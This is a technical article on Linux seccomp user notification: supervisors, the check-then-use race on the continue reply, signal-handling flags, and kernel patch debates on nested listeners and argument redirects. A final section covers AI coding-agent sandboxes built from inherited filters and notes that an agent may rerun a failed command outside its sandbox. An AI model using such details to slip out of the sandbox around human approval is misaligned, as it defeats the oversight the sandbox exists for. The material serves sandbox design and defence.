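With user notification, the compiler makes an ordinary system call, a filter returns notify, and the kernel holds the call until a supervisor, which is another process, decides the result. This works even if the compiler has no code for sending requests to the supervisor. It would need such code to use a broker.

The filter is as permanent as any other, but the supervisor is an ordinary program and can change its own rules at any time. It can also use information that a filter lacks, such as the contents of the target's memory or the number of earlier calls. For example, it could let the build tool start ten compilers and refuse the eleventh.

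### Setting up the listener

A typical use of user notification is in container managers, according to the Linux kernel documentation. These services start and look after containers, usually with more privileges than the programs inside them. Suppose a backup program in a container needs to mount a disk, which means attaching the disk's file system to a directory. The kernel would refuse because the program lacks the necessary capability. The manager has this capability and can mount the disk for the program.

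The manager prepares for this when it starts the container:

1. It forks. The child installs a filter that returns notify for `mount`, with a flag that makes `seccomp()` return a new file descriptor. This descriptor is the listener.
2. The child sends a copy of the listener to the manager over a local socket. Alternatively, the manager can copy it out of the child with the system call `pidfd_getfd`.
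3. The child calls exec to start the container's first program. The kernel has marked the child's own copy of the listener to close at exec, so the new program does not receive it.

Any process that has the listener can answer held calls, so a program in the container that kept a copy could approve its own requests through a second process. The filter also must not return notify for the call that sends the listener to the supervisor, because the child would then wait for an answer that the supervisor can't give without the listener.

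### A mount request from start to finish

The backup program calls `mount` with the addresses of three pieces of text: the disk `/dev/sdb1`, the directory `/data` and the file system type `ext4`. The call then goes through these steps, which come from the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* and the Linux kernel source:

1. The kernel runs the filter chain. Notify is the most restrictive verdict that any filter returns, so the kernel does not execute the call yet.
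2. The kernel adds a notification to the queue of the filter that returned notify, wakes the manager and puts the backup program's thread to sleep.
3. The manager reads the notification from the listener. It contains an ID for this request, the ID of the waiting thread and the same 64-byte record that the filters received.
4. The record holds only addresses, so the manager opens the file `/proc/<thread ID>/mem`, through which Linux gives access to a process's memory. It asks the kernel whether the request is still live and then copies the three pieces of text.
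5. The manager asks again whether the request is live, and compares the text with its rules.
6. It mounts the disk in the container's mount namespace, so that the disk appears in the container's directory tree and not the manager's.
7. It sends a reply with the request's ID and the value 0, which `mount` returns when it succeeds.
8. The kernel wakes the thread and makes `mount` return 0. The backup program continues as if it had mounted the disk itself.

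The kernel tracks each request through three states:

| State | When it begins | What the supervisor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The kernel queues the notification | Read it |
| Sent | The supervisor has read it | Check that it is live, add a file descriptor, reply |
| Replied | The supervisor has replied or the listener has closed | Nothing more |

A request gets exactly one reply. If the supervisor sends a second one, the kernel rejects it.

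### Why the supervisor has to check twice

The check in step 4 ensures that the manager reads the right process's memory. The backup program could die just after the manager read the notification, and the kernel could give its thread ID to a new process, whose memory file the manager would then open. The manager therefore checks after opening the file. If the thread was still waiting at that point, its ID had not been reused, so the open file belongs to the right process.

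The check in step 5 detects a request that the backup program has abandoned while still running. A signal can interrupt the waiting thread, for example when a timer runs out. The thread then leaves `mount`, handles the signal and moves on, and may reuse the memory that held the disk's name. If the manager read the reused memory, it would get arbitrary bytes and might try to mount a disk by that name. A supervisor therefore has to repeat the check after reading the target's memory and before acting on what it read.

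The same problem makes it unsafe for a supervisor to write to the target's memory, according to the Linux man-pages. No check can prevent this, because the target might abandon the call between the check and the write. This limits which calls a supervisor can carry out, since many return results by writing to memory that the caller supplies.

### The possible replies

| Reply | Effect on the target | Available since |
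|---|---|---|
| Value | The call appears to succeed and returns a number that the supervisor chose | Linux 5.0 |
| Error | The call appears to fail with an error code that the supervisor chose | Linux 5.0 |
| Continue | The kernel executes the call as the target made it | Linux 5.5 |
| File descriptor | The target receives a copy of one of the supervisor's descriptors | Linux 5.9 |

The kernel does not check whether the supervisor's return value makes sense for the system call. In the manual page's example program, the supervisor handles `mkdir`, which creates a directory. When the target asks for `/tmp/x`, the supervisor creates it and returns 6, the length of the path, although a successful `mkdir` normally returns 0.

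For calls that return a file descriptor, such as `openat` and `socket`, the supervisor must place a copy of the descriptor in the target's table before replying. Each process has its own table, so if the supervisor opened a file as number 7 and simply replied with 7, that number would refer to a different file in the target, or to none. To add the copy, the kernel briefly wakes the waiting thread, which adds the descriptor to its own table and reports the number it received. Linux Security Modules can still block the transfer, as they can when one process sends a descriptor to another over a socket.

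Originally, the supervisor added the descriptor to the target with one operation and sent the reply with another. If a signal interrupted the target between the two, the target was left with an open file that its code had no reference to. Since Linux 5.14, a single operation can do both. If the target cannot accept the descriptor, for example because it has too many open files, the call stays on hold and the supervisor can send a different reply.

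Christian Brauner proposed the continue reply in September 2019. A filter can't read the file system type, so it has to hold every `mount` call to catch the ones that need help. Programs in a container can often mount a tmpfs, a temporary file system in memory, without help. With the continue reply, the manager can hand those calls back to the kernel, which executes them without running the filters again, and carry out only the rest itself.

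### One listener for a whole family of processes

A listener belongs to a filter, not to a process. Every process in the container inherits the filter from the first process, so all their `mount` calls arrive on the same descriptor, and the manager does not need to do anything when a process forks. It can tell the callers apart by the thread ID in each notification, which is 0 if the thread is in a process ID namespace that the supervisor cannot see into.

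Several threads of the manager can read from one listener, and each notification goes to only one of them. This lets the manager handle a quick request while a slow mount is in progress. In the April 2026 kernel source, one process cannot have filters with separate listeners, and developers have argued about whether to allow this.

A process in the container can prevent the manager from receiving its calls if the existing filters let it install another filter. For example, the new filter can return an error for `mount`, which takes precedence over notify. The manual page describes this as a way to bypass the supervisor. The call still does not run, so the bypass does not help an attacker who wants access to the disk, but it would matter to a supervisor that relies on notifications for a complete record of what programs attempted.

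When the last process under the filter exits, no more notifications can arrive. In the April 2026 source, a supervisor's attempt to read one after that returns promptly, because of a change Andrei Vagin posted in June 2024. The manual page's warning that the supervisor will wait forever is out of date.

### If the supervisor dies

The kernel closes a process's descriptors when the process exits, so if the manager crashes while holding the only copy of the listener, the container's waiting and later `mount` calls fail with ENOSYS. None of these calls runs, so a crash cannot give the container more access.

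The damage is permanent for processes already running. According to a comment in the kernel source, there is currently no way to attach to a filter's notifications again. A restarted manager cannot create a new listener for the old filter, and the filter cannot be removed, so the container has to restart before its programs can mount disks through the manager. Another process can prevent this by keeping a spare copy of the listener and handing it to the new manager.

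The drawback of a spare copy is that the kernel does not return ENOSYS if the manager crashes while another process holds the listener. The kernel sets no time limit on a held call, so the backup program waits until it gets a reply or a signal interrupts it. The same happens if the manager hangs without crashing.

### The check-then-use race

The continue reply is dangerous when a supervisor uses it to enforce rules about file names. Suppose that a supervisor lets the compiler open files only in `/project`, and that an attacker has taken over the compiler and wants the developer's private key in `/home/dev/key`. The attacker uses two threads, which share the compiler's memory:

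| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Supervisor | Path in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `openat` and goes to sleep | | | `/project/main.c` |
| 2 | Asleep | | Reads the path and approves it | `/project/main.c` |
| 3 | Asleep | Overwrites the path | | `/home/dev/key` |
| 4 | Asleep | | Replies "continue" | `/home/dev/key` |
| 5 | Resumes the call, and the kernel reads the path and opens the key | | | `/home/dev/key` |

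The kernel puts only the calling thread to sleep, so thread 2 can run throughout. If the supervisor checks after step 3 whether the request is still live, the check succeeds because thread 1 is still waiting. Reading the path a second time only shortens the time thread 2 has to change it. The attacker can also try as often as necessary, with thread 2 switching the path back and forth while thread 1 repeats the call.

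The kernel documentation advises supervisors to copy all arguments into their own memory before deciding. Copying guarantees that the decision is based on one consistent version of the path, but it does not make the continue reply safe. Wang explained in May 2026 that the kernel reads the target's memory again when the call resumes. He added that the attacker does not need a second thread if another process shares the target's memory.

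Arguments that are plain numbers are safer to check than pointers, because other threads cannot change the sleeping thread's registers. For example, a supervisor that counts new processes and lets the first ten calls continue does not depend on memory that an attacker can rewrite. File descriptors are an exception, because another thread can close the file and open a different one under the same number.

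### The manual's warning

According to the manual page, user notification "must not be used to make security policy decisions about the system call", and a supervisor may send the continue reply only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block the call after an attacker had rewritten its arguments.

The container manager meets this condition. Suppose a program in the container asks to mount a tmpfs, the manager replies "continue", and a second thread changes the type to `ext4` and the source to a disk. The kernel then handles the call as an ordinary request from the container and refuses it because the program lacks the capability to mount disks. The "continue" reply never gives the target more rights than it already has.

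The compiler's supervisor does not meet that requirement. The compiler runs under the developer's account, which has permission to read the private key, so the kernel's own checks would allow the read. The supervisor's rule is the only protection, and the attacker can get around it. The continue reply would be acceptable if the compiler also ran under Landlock rules that denied access to everything outside `/project`, but then the supervisor's path check would add little.

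Wang concluded that a supervisor without special privileges can refuse calls or allow them unconditionally, but cannot safely allow a call based on a path or network address it has read. He develops Sandlock, an AI agent sandbox that depends on such decisions. He proposed that the kernel copy the arguments when the supervisor examines them and use this copy when the call resumes. The kernel already copies a path before acting on it, so the change would mainly have made it do so earlier.

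The proposal required changes wherever the kernel reads such arguments, including the code that handles file names, handles network addresses and starts programs. Brauner rejected it the next day, calling it "just not acceptable at all" in his reply to the part on file names. By July, Wang was working on a different design that redirects the call to a protected copy in the target's memory.

### Acting on the target's behalf

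A supervisor can avoid the race by making the system call itself. In the compiler example, it would copy the path into its own memory, check the copy, open the file using the copy and place the descriptor in the compiler's file descriptor table. Thread 2 can still overwrite the original path, but the kernel never reads it. The manager's `mount` is safe from this race for the same reason.

The supervisor then has to reproduce what the kernel would have done for the target. If the compiler tries to open `main.c` without giving a directory, the supervisor has to look in the compiler's current directory, not its own. When the supervisor opens the file, the kernel checks the supervisor's permissions instead of the compiler's. A supervisor that runs as root can open files that the developer could not, so it has to enforce the developer's permissions itself.

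The file system can change too. A path that begins with `/project` may pass through a symbolic link (a file that refers to another location), and an attacker could replace a directory with such a link after the supervisor checks the path. Copying the path does not prevent this, but the supervisor can use `openat2` to make the kernel refuse any path that leads out of the project's directory.

A supervisor needs extra care with calls that wait for outside events, such as `accept`, which may wait hours for a network connection. If the supervisor makes this call for a server and a signal interrupts the server, the kernel does not notify the supervisor. The supervisor may then keep waiting and occupy a network port that the server is trying to reuse. The manual page suggests either using a separate thread to check regularly whether the request is still live, or waiting on the seccomp listener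 and the network socket together.

### When a signal interrupts a held call

Signals can disrupt quick calls too. Suppose the manager has mounted the disk but has not yet replied when a signal reaches the backup program. If the program has a handler for the signal, the kernel cancels the wait and runs the handler. Depending on how the program set up the handler, either `mount` then fails with EINTR ("interrupted"), although the disk is now mounted, or the kernel restarts the call and the manager receives a second request for the same mount. Either way, the manager's reply to the first request fails because that request no longer exists.

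Signals that interrupt a system call while the supervisor is handling it became a practical problem with Go programs. Dhillon (2022) explained in *Handle seccomp notification preemption* that Go had begun to interrupt system calls that run for more than 10 milliseconds. Mounting a file system can take longer, and it is hard to write a supervisor that copes with interruptions halfway through a mount. Dhillon added a flag called WAIT_KILLABLE_RECV, which a process can set when it installs the filter. With this flag, once the supervisor has read the notification, only a fatal signal can end the target's wait, and other signals are delayed until the supervisor replies. A signal that arrives before then still interrupts the call, but the supervisor has not yet started any work.

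According to the commit message, even with the flag set, the target stays in the ordinary sleep when the supervisor reads the notification, because the kernel would have to wake it just to switch it to the more protected sleep. The kernel checks the request's state only when a signal or a new descriptor wakes the target. If the supervisor has read the notification by then, the kernel puts the target back to sleep, this time in the protected way.

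That check had a mistake, which Johannes Nixdorf corrected in July 2025. The kernel tested only whether the request was in the sent state. If the supervisor replied quickly, the request could enter the replied state before the target woke up. A signal at that moment made the test fail, so the kernel treated the call as interrupted and discarded the reply, even though the supervisor had already done the work. The corrected test accepts both states.

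Nixdorf also wrote a test for the fault. The target makes up to 100,000 held calls while a timer sends it a signal every millisecond. Before each call, the target writes one byte to a pipe it shares with the supervisor, which reads one byte for every notification. If the kernel wrongly restarts a call, the supervisor receives a notification with no matching byte. On Nixdorf's machine, the test detected the fault in 999 of 1,000 runs.

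A further flag, RESTART_BEFORE_RECV, covers signals that arrive before the supervisor has read the notification. The kernel source did not include it at the start of April 2026, but the kernel documentation now describes it. The flag protects programs that do not expect EINTR. Programs that call `close`, for example, usually don't retry after this error, because `close` hardly ever fails that way without a supervisor. With the flag set, the kernel runs the program's signal handler, then restarts the call and runs the filters on it again. This is safe because neither the kernel nor the supervisor has acted on the call yet.

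The table shows what happens when a signal with a handler reaches the target:

| Flags on the filter | Before the supervisor reads the notification | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | The call fails with EINTR or restarts, depending on the handler | The same |
| WAIT_KILLABLE_RECV | The call fails with EINTR or restarts, depending on the handler | The signal waits for the reply |
| RESTART_BEFORE_RECV | The call restarts | The call fails with EINTR or restarts, depending on the handler |
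| Both | The call restarts | The signal waits for the reply |

Restarting has drawbacks, so the flag is optional. Some programs use a signal to give up on a call that takes too long, and this no longer works while the notification is in the queue. Each restart also moves the request to the end of the queue, so frequent signals could delay it indefinitely. The signal handler may change the path or other arguments in memory, so the supervisor has to examine the restarted call as a new one. The flag does not prevent the check-then-use race.

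Supervisors must also expect some notifications to disappear before they can be read. During the manual page's review in 2020, Jann Horn described a supervisor that watches a listener and another descriptor at the same time. The kernel reports a notification, a signal interrupts the target, and the supervisor then tries to read a notification that no longer exists. Horn expected the supervisor to get stuck on the read and stop handling its other descriptor, and Cook (2020) agreed in *For review*. In the April 2026 source, the read fails with the error ENOENT instead of waiting. According to the kernel documentation, supervisors should respond to this error by waiting again, and it becomes routine with RESTART_BEFORE_RECV.

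### What a held call costs

Rossi and colleagues measured 5,167 ns for a held `getpid` call, which is close to the minimum for a held call because `getpid` has no arguments in memory to examine. The kernel still has to wake the supervisor, wait while it makes at least two system calls, one to read the notification and one to reply, and then wake the target. For the backup program's `mount`, the manager also opens and reads the program's memory and checks the request twice.

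At about 5 microseconds per call, a compiler that opened 2,000 files would spend about 10 milliseconds on exchanges with the supervisor. Calls that the filters always allow are no slower, because the kernel still uses its cache to allow them. A supervisor can reduce the delay with a listener setting that makes the kernel wake each side on the processor where the other was running. This works well for held calls because the target is idle while the supervisor works.

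## What happens when several supervisors share one filter chain

A container manager's filter applies to every process in the container, including programs that need a supervisor of their own. Suppose the build tool runs in the container and supervises the files the compiler opens. The compiler's chain would then have two filters that return notify, each with a different supervisor. The kernel prevents this by allowing only one listener per chain. In 2025 and 2026, developers proposed two changes that would let supervisors do more, but disagreed about how the kernel should combine the supervisors' decisions with the rest of the chain.

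### Fixed and delegated verdicts

Letting the lowest verdict win works for kill, trap, error, log and allow because each of these determines what happens to the call. If one filter returns error and another returns allow, the kernel can skip the call without violating either filter, since allow doesn't require the call to run.

Notify and trace let another process decide what happens to a system call. When a filter returns notify, the supervisor can let the call run, make it fail or have it return a made-up value. The filter returns `0x7fc00000` in all three cases, so the kernel can't use this value to determine how strict the supervisor's decision will be.

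Suppose the manager's filter and the build tool's filter both return notify for `openat`. The values are equal and the newest filter wins a tie, so the kernel would consult only the build tool's supervisor:

| Build tool's supervisor replies | Manager would have replied | If the stricter reply won | If only the newest supervisor replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Error | Call fails | Call fails |
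| Error | Continue | Call fails | Call fails |
| Continue | Error | Call fails | Call runs |
| Continue | Continue | Call runs | Call runs |

The third row is the problem because the kernel executes the call after "continue" without running the filters again, so the manager cannot refuse it. An attacker in the container could install a filter that returns notify for every call the manager supervises, and have a second process answer "continue" each time.

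This would do little harm for `mount`, which the kernel would still refuse, but it would matter for a call that only the outer supervisor would refuse.

### One listener per chain

When a process asks for a listener, the kernel checks its chain from the newest filter to the oldest. If any filter already has a listener, the installation fails with EBUSY, the error for a resource in use. The limit applies to each chain, not the whole filter tree, so a manager can have a separate listener for each of its containers.

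The check for an existing listener originally had a race between threads. After one thread passed it, another could use TSYNC to give the first thread a filter with a listener before the first had finished installing its own. Horn (2020), in *[PATCH] seccomp* fixed this by moving the check under the lock that protects filter installation.

In May 2020 Cook asked on LKML why a filter chain could have only one listener. He reasoned that a supervisor either fakes a result or lets the call continue, so there was nothing to combine. Tycho Andersen answered that Lutomirski had asked for the limit. Andersen saw no technical reason for it, but said that several listeners might have behaved confusingly and that nobody had needed more than one.

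The continue reply, which Linux 5.5 had added a few months earlier, does provide a technical reason. Before then, a supervisor could only return a value or an error, and the kernel never executed a held call. A second supervisor could have changed the result the program received, but could not have made the kernel run a call that the first supervisor would have blocked.

The limit does not cover tracers. If an outer filter returns trace and an inner filter returns notify, notify takes precedence because it is the lower value. If the inner supervisor then replies "continue", the kernel runs the call without involving the tracer. A sandbox that relies on a tracer therefore has to stop the programs inside it from creating listeners.

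The limit also doesn't guarantee that the outer supervisor receives every call its filter would hold. If an inner filter returns an error for `mount`, the outer supervisor is not notified of the attempt. The same happens if both filters return notify but the inner one has no listener, because the inner filter's result takes precedence and the call fails with ENOSYS.

### What the limit costs nested containers

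A filter chain can have only one listener, so once an outer program creates one, the programs nested inside it cannot. Mikhalitsyn (2025) described how this affects LXC, a container system that can run containers inside other containers, in *seccomp listeners for nested containers*, a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference in Tokyo. The outer runtime may intercept `mknod`, which creates device files, while the inner runtime needs to intercept `sysinfo`, which reports figures such as the amount of memory. The inner runtime cannot have a listener even though the two supervisors would never handle the same call.

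According to Mikhalitsyn, container runtimes often work around this by switching off their listeners when they detect that they are already confined. The inner container then starts, but without the features that depend on a supervisor.

In the 2020 discussion, Cook worried that systemd might start using a listener and leave none for containers. That October, he wrote on LKML that he liked the one-listener limit but expected it to change. Only container managers used listeners at the time. If a background service began to isolate one of its threads with a listener, it could start failing when run under a container manager that also had one.

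### The nested-listener patches

On 1 December 2025, Alexander Mikhalitsyn of Canonical posted patches to lift the limit. A second version followed the next day, with more code comments and Andersen's approval. The third came on 11 December, the day before the talk. Mikhalitsyn, in *[PATCH v3 0/7] seccomp*, describes it as almost completely rewritten. The earlier versions used a fixed-size array on the kernel's stack, which limited how deeply listeners could be nested. Version 3 removed both the array and the nesting limit, and added more tests.

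A process that creates a listener would have to say whether it accepts further listeners below it, by setting a new flag called ALLOW_NESTED_LISTENERS. Mikhalitsyn, in *[PATCH v3 6/7] seccomp*, explains that every listener already in the chain must have the flag before a process can add another:

| Listeners already in the chain, oldest first | Request for another listener |
|---|---|
| None | Succeeds |
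| Manager, without the flag | Fails with EBUSY |
| Manager, with the flag | Succeeds |
| Manager, with the flag; build tool, without it | Fails with EBUSY |
| Manager, with the flag; build tool, with it | Succeeds |

The kernel only has to check the nearest listener. If the build tool has a listener below the manager's, the manager must have set the flag, or the build tool could not have installed its listener. The same reasoning applies to any listeners further out.

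Existing software does not set the flag, so a kernel update alone would change nothing. The developers of each outer runtime would have to decide that their supervisor works correctly with others below it before setting the flag. Lutomirski found the proposed documentation unclear about whether the flag permits listeners added later or lets a process add one below an existing listener. He had to read the code to confirm that it permits listeners added later.

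### The January 2026 discussion

In January, Andrei Vagin questioned the need for the flag and suggested a different way to combine filters. The kernel would run them one at a time, starting with the newest. If a filter returned notify, the kernel would stop there and consult that filter's supervisor. If the supervisor replied "continue", the kernel would go on to the older filters.

Aleksa Sarai defended the flag because user notification can easily cause a deadlock even with a single supervisor, leaving processes waiting for each other forever. But he acknowledged that a runtime can prevent nesting without the flag, because an outer filter can already refuse requests for new listeners. Vagin added that a fatal signal can always end both the process and its manager.

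Sarai saw no strong reason for the order of evaluation to depart from seccomp's long-standing rule that the strictest verdict takes precedence. Lutomirski disagreed. He thought of a program and its inner filter as a single unit that the outer filter restricts. If the inner filter returns an error, this unit has made no system call, so it seemed odd to him that an outer filter could still kill the program for making one. He also asked why an inner supervisor should not be able to emulate an operation that the outer filter forbids, as long as the supervisor never makes the forbidden call.

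According to Vagin, the existing rule that the kernel runs every filter on the original request affects gVisor in practice. An outer filter can block the sandboxed program's system calls even though gVisor handles them itself.

### Resuming a call with different arguments

Cong Wang's patches, which raised the same question, were meant to close the check-then-use race, in which the target changes a path after the supervisor has approved it. The first version had the kernel keep copies of the arguments. After Brauner rejected it, *[RFC PATCH v2 0/3] seccomp* proposed having seccomp carry out selected calls itself. Lutomirski then suggested on LKML that the supervisor put the arguments in memory that the target cannot change, and point the call there. The third version, of 12 June, adopted this idea.

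Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, describes the design as it stood on 24 July. If the compiler tries to open `/project/main.c`, it works like this:

1. The kernel holds the call. The supervisor copies the path and checks it.
2. The supervisor writes the approved path into a memfd, a file that exists only in memory, and seals the file against further writing.
3. At the supervisor's request, the kernel maps this file into the compiler's memory. The mapping, called a pin, is read-only, and no thread of the compiler can remove, move or overwrite it.
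4. The supervisor replies with a redirect, which replaces the address of the original path with the address of the copy. The kernel checks that the copy lies entirely within the pin.
5. The kernel resumes `openat` and reads the path from the pin. Afterwards it restores the original address, so the compiler does not notice the substitution.

The attacker's second thread can still overwrite the original path, but the kernel no longer reads it. The compiler needs no special code for this. A cooperative program could set up protected memory before it is exposed to attack, but a supervisor that starts somebody else's program through fork and exec cannot count on the program to do so.

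The method suits only some calls. According to Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v5 6/7] docs/seccomp*, a pin can hold data that the kernel reads, such as a path or a network address. If the kernel must write a result there, the call fails because the pin is read-only. The supervisor can also replace plain numeric arguments, but not the system call number. It cannot redirect calls that create processes or threads, because the new child would start with the substituted values in its registers and nothing would restore them.

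### Lutomirski's unshare example

On 13 June Lutomirski answered the third version on LKML with the words "Here there be dragons". The pinned mapping made sense to him, but the redirect did not fit the way the kernel combines filters. He gave this example:

1. A container's outer filter returns an error for `unshare`, as Docker's does.
2. A program in the container installs an inner filter that returns notify for system call 12345, a number that no real call uses.
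3. The program forks, and its child makes call 12345.
4. The program, acting as supervisor, redirects the call to `unshare`.
5. The kernel executes `unshare`, although the outer filter forbids it.

The outer filter ran only once, on call 12345. The kernel never showed it the call that ran in the end.

The example would fail as written, for two reasons. Docker's filter rejects system call numbers it does not list, so call 12345 would return an error before reaching any supervisor. Wang's redirect also replaced only arguments, so it could not turn one system call into another. But the same attack works by changing only arguments. Suppose the outer filter checks the flags passed to `unshare`, which it can do because they are a plain number. It allows the call when the flags only give the thread a separate table of file descriptors, and rejects it when they request a new user namespace. The child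 makes the allowed call, and after it passes the outer filter, the inner supervisor replaces the flags with ones that request a new user namespace.

Wang later described the fault similarly. Notify takes effect only if every other filter returned something at least as permissive for the original registers. Those results don't determine what the filters would return after the supervisor changes the registers.

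### Three ways to combine the filters

Lutomirski proposed that the kernel track its position in the chain, starting with the innermost filter and moving outward only while the call was still due to run. His proposal resembles Vagin's from January, but adds that the outer filters would check the call as the supervisor had rewritten it. In the example, the outer filter would receive the forbidden `unshare` and could block it, kill the program or refer the call to its own supervisor.

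Wang first proposed a smaller change on LKML on 20 June, which would keep the existing rule for the first pass and, after a redirect, take a second minimum over the outer filters only. He feared that removing the minimum altogether could break existing filters. Lutomirski was not convinced that the minimum preserved any useful behaviour, although he noted that Cook was very conservative about such changes, "with good reason". Lutomirski also asked what should happen if the second pass led to another supervisor.

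Three days later, Wang wrote on LKML that he had replaced the second minimum with a walk outward through the chain, one filter at a time. The first filter that does not allow the substituted call determines the result. If the next filter out returns an error and the one beyond it returns kill, the program receives the error, whereas with a second minimum the kernel would have killed it.

Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 6/8] seccomp*, contains the finished form of this walk. It treats most verdicts as Lutomirski proposed, but it begins only after a redirect:

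| Verdict | Lutomirski's evaluation, for every call | Version 7, after a redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Run the next filter out | Run the next filter out |
| Log | Not mentioned | Log the call and run the next filter out |
| Error, trap or kill | Apply the verdict and stop | Apply the verdict and stop |
| Notify | Consult this filter's supervisor; if the call is to go ahead, run the next filter on the call as it now stands | Consult this filter's supervisor; after a plain "continue", run the next filter |
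| Trace | Treat much like an error | Skip the call with ENOSYS |

Both designs stop the attack in the example. They differ when the outer filter refuses the original call, as when an inner supervisor wants to imitate an `unshare` that the container forbids:

| Rule | Outer filter allows the original call but refuses the substituted one | Outer filter refuses the original call, which the inner supervisor would imitate |
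|---|---|---|
| One minimum over the original call | The forbidden call runs | The call fails, and the kernel does not consult the supervisor |
| Innermost first, then outward on the new call | The call fails | The supervisor imitates the call |
| Version 7 | The call fails | The call fails, and the kernel does not consult the supervisor |

With a single minimum, the kernel checks that the outer filters permit the original call, then executes the substituted call without checking it. Lutomirski's rule checks only the substituted call. Version 7 requires the outer filters to permit both calls, except where an outer supervisor or tracer decides the call. It therefore protects the outer filters as well as Lutomirski's rule does but permits less.

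Lutomirski's rule would help nested containers and gVisor more, since an outer filter would act only on calls that are about to reach the kernel. It would also change what existing filters do. At present, if an outer filter kills any program that attempts a certain call, nothing running under that filter can prevent it. Under the new rule, an attacker could first install an inner filter that returns an error for the call, then attempt the call and survive. Lutomirski saw no harm in this, because the call still would not run. But a developer may use the kill verdict to stop a program that has started to misbehave, and that program would now keep running. He acknowledged that the change might be "scary" enough to require each filter to opt in.

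Version 7 avoids this by leaving the first pass unchanged. Programs that do not use redirects behave as before, and the cache of always-allowed calls still works. However, version 7 solves less of the problem of several supervisors, because the kernel starts the walk only if the supervisor has redirected the call. After a plain "continue" from an inner supervisor, the kernel still executes the call without notifying any supervisor further out. The walk therefore could not replace the single-listener limit without further changes.

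The walk also skips filters newer than the supervisor's own. If the compiler has added its own filter below the supervisor's, the kernel does not run that filter on the substituted call. This fits Lutomirski's view of the inner filter and the program as one unit, and it keeps the kernel from consulting the same supervisor in a loop. But it also means that the compiler's thread can execute a call its own filter refuses, if the outer supervisor substitutes that call.

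### Signals and other complications

Lutomirski also objected that a signal can interrupt the redirected call, and the kernel may then restart it. The restart could use the original arguments or the substituted ones, and the supervisor might have to know which.

Later versions restore the original arguments before the kernel handles the signal. If the call restarts in the usual way, it goes through the filters again and the supervisor receives a new notification. Some calls that wait, such as `nanosleep`, can resume without going through the filters again and would keep the substituted arguments. Wang's documentation advises against redirecting these calls.

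For a day or so in June, Wang considered another design, in which the supervisor would name any system call and its arguments, and seccomp would execute that call in the target. The call would use a separate set of register values, so nothing would need restoring afterwards. Lutomirski asked on LKML what would happen to kernel code and tracers that read the thread's real registers, and how interrupted calls would restart. In a second message he raised the x32 convention, which the kernel recognises from the system call number in the real registers. Wang returned to redirects in version 4.

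The series also allows only one listener in a chain to use redirects, as Lutomirski had suggested. A request for a second redirecting listener fails with EBUSY, so the kernel never has to undo two substitutions in the same call. Ordinary listeners are not limited this way, so an outer supervisor without the redirect flag can still refuse a substituted call or let it continue.

### How the kernel handles calls rewritten by a tracer

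Rewritten calls have been a problem before, with tracers that use `ptrace`. In May 2016, Cook (2016), in *[PATCH] seccomp*, described how a tracer could replace a permitted call with a forbidden one after the filters had run. The usual advice was to block `ptrace` in the filter, which was inconvenient in containers where people wanted to use debuggers.

There were two ways to exploit the gap, and Cook closed both:

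- A tracer can ask to stop a thread at every system call, whatever its filters return. On x86, Cook, in *x86/ptrace*, moved the filters so that they run after this stop and therefore see the tracer's changes.
- A filter can alert a tracer by returning trace. In this case the filters have to run first, because one of them causes the alert. Cook (2016), in *[PATCH 05/14] seccomp*, made the kernel run them again afterwards.

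The Linux kernel documentation does not reflect the second change. In November 2026 it still stated that the seccomp check "will not be run again after the tracer is notified", and warned that tracers could use this to escape. This is correct only for kernels before Linux 4.8. In the code that Wang was modifying in July 2026, the function that evaluates filters still has a parameter called `recheck_after_trace`, which marks the second run. Developers who write sandboxes for current kernels can rely on that run.

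The second run covers the whole chain, so both the original call and the rewritten one must get past every filter. Lutomirski called this "a total mess" that cannot handle complex cases, but considered it approximately secure. He complained that Wang's third version lacked even this protection.

After a redirect, Wang starts the walk just outside the redirecting filter instead of rerunning the whole chain, as the kernel does for tracers. In a full rerun, the filter that returned notify for `openat` would normally do so again for the substituted `openat`, since the system call number is the same. The kernel handles the equivalent case for tracers by executing the call if the second result is trace. If it did the same for notify, the redirecting filter would again take precedence over an outer filter that also returned notify, and the outer filter's supervisor would not be consulted.

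Tracers and supervisors do not combine well either. If an outer filter returns trace during the walk, version 7 rejects the call without notifying the tracer. This is because the tracer might rewrite the call again, and Wang saw no sound way to continue after that.

### Whether notification should enforce security

Apart from his doubts about the order of the filters, Cook asked on 23 June what would use the feature. He also wrote that he would prefer not to make user notification a security boundary, because it has "so many corner cases". By a security boundary he meant using a supervisor's decisions to contain a hostile program, which the manual page also warns against. Wang replied on LKML that the first user would be Sandlock, which was then relying on `ptrace` for the same purpose. Wang described that approach as ugly and slow.

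The later versions give Cook's concern some support. Between versions 3 and 7, Wang added special treatment for calls that create processes, returns from signal handlers, 32-bit programs, tracers and limits on a process's memory. Version 7's eight patches change 69 files, many of them in parts of the kernel unrelated to seccomp, because the kernel had no general way to place a mapping in another process's memory. However, Wang's tests covered many of these cases, and all 121 tests in the seccomp suite passed.

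The proposed redirects would meet a real need by letting the kernel execute the call as the target, with the target's permissions, using the arguments the supervisor had checked. They would also work for exec, which a supervisor cannot perform on the target's behalf.

Neither series appears to have been merged into the kernel by early November 2026. Both would add text to the kernel's guide to seccomp filters, but the 9 November version doesn't mention nested listeners or redirects. It does cover RESTART_BEFORE_RECV, a recent addition to user notification, so that part of the guide had been updated. Until one of the proposals or something like it is merged, a program under a container manager that already has a listener cannot create its own, and a supervisor that replies "continue" cannot guarantee which path the kernel will read.

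## How AI agent sandboxes use inherited filters

A coding agent is a program that lets an AI model work on a software project. The model writes a shell command, the agent runs it, and the model uses the output to decide on the next command. A short command can start many programs, and nobody can reliably list them in advance. For example, `npm install` downloads the packages that a JavaScript project needs and runs their set-up scripts, which may start compilers or download more files.

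A command's text doesn't show every program it will start. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting that lets chosen commands run outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic, an entry for `docker` doesn't match a script that calls Docker internally, or even the Docker program under its full path. A seccomp filter applies regardless of a program's name. If the agent's child process installs the filter before starting the shell, the filter covers everything the shell starts, while the agent itself stays unfiltered and can still contact the model.

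Permanent filters cause fewer problems for an agent than for a server that runs for months, because most of an agent's commands finish quickly. If a filter is too strict for a command, the agent can run it again in a new child process with looser rules. Claude Code may retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and in its manual mode it normally asks the user first.

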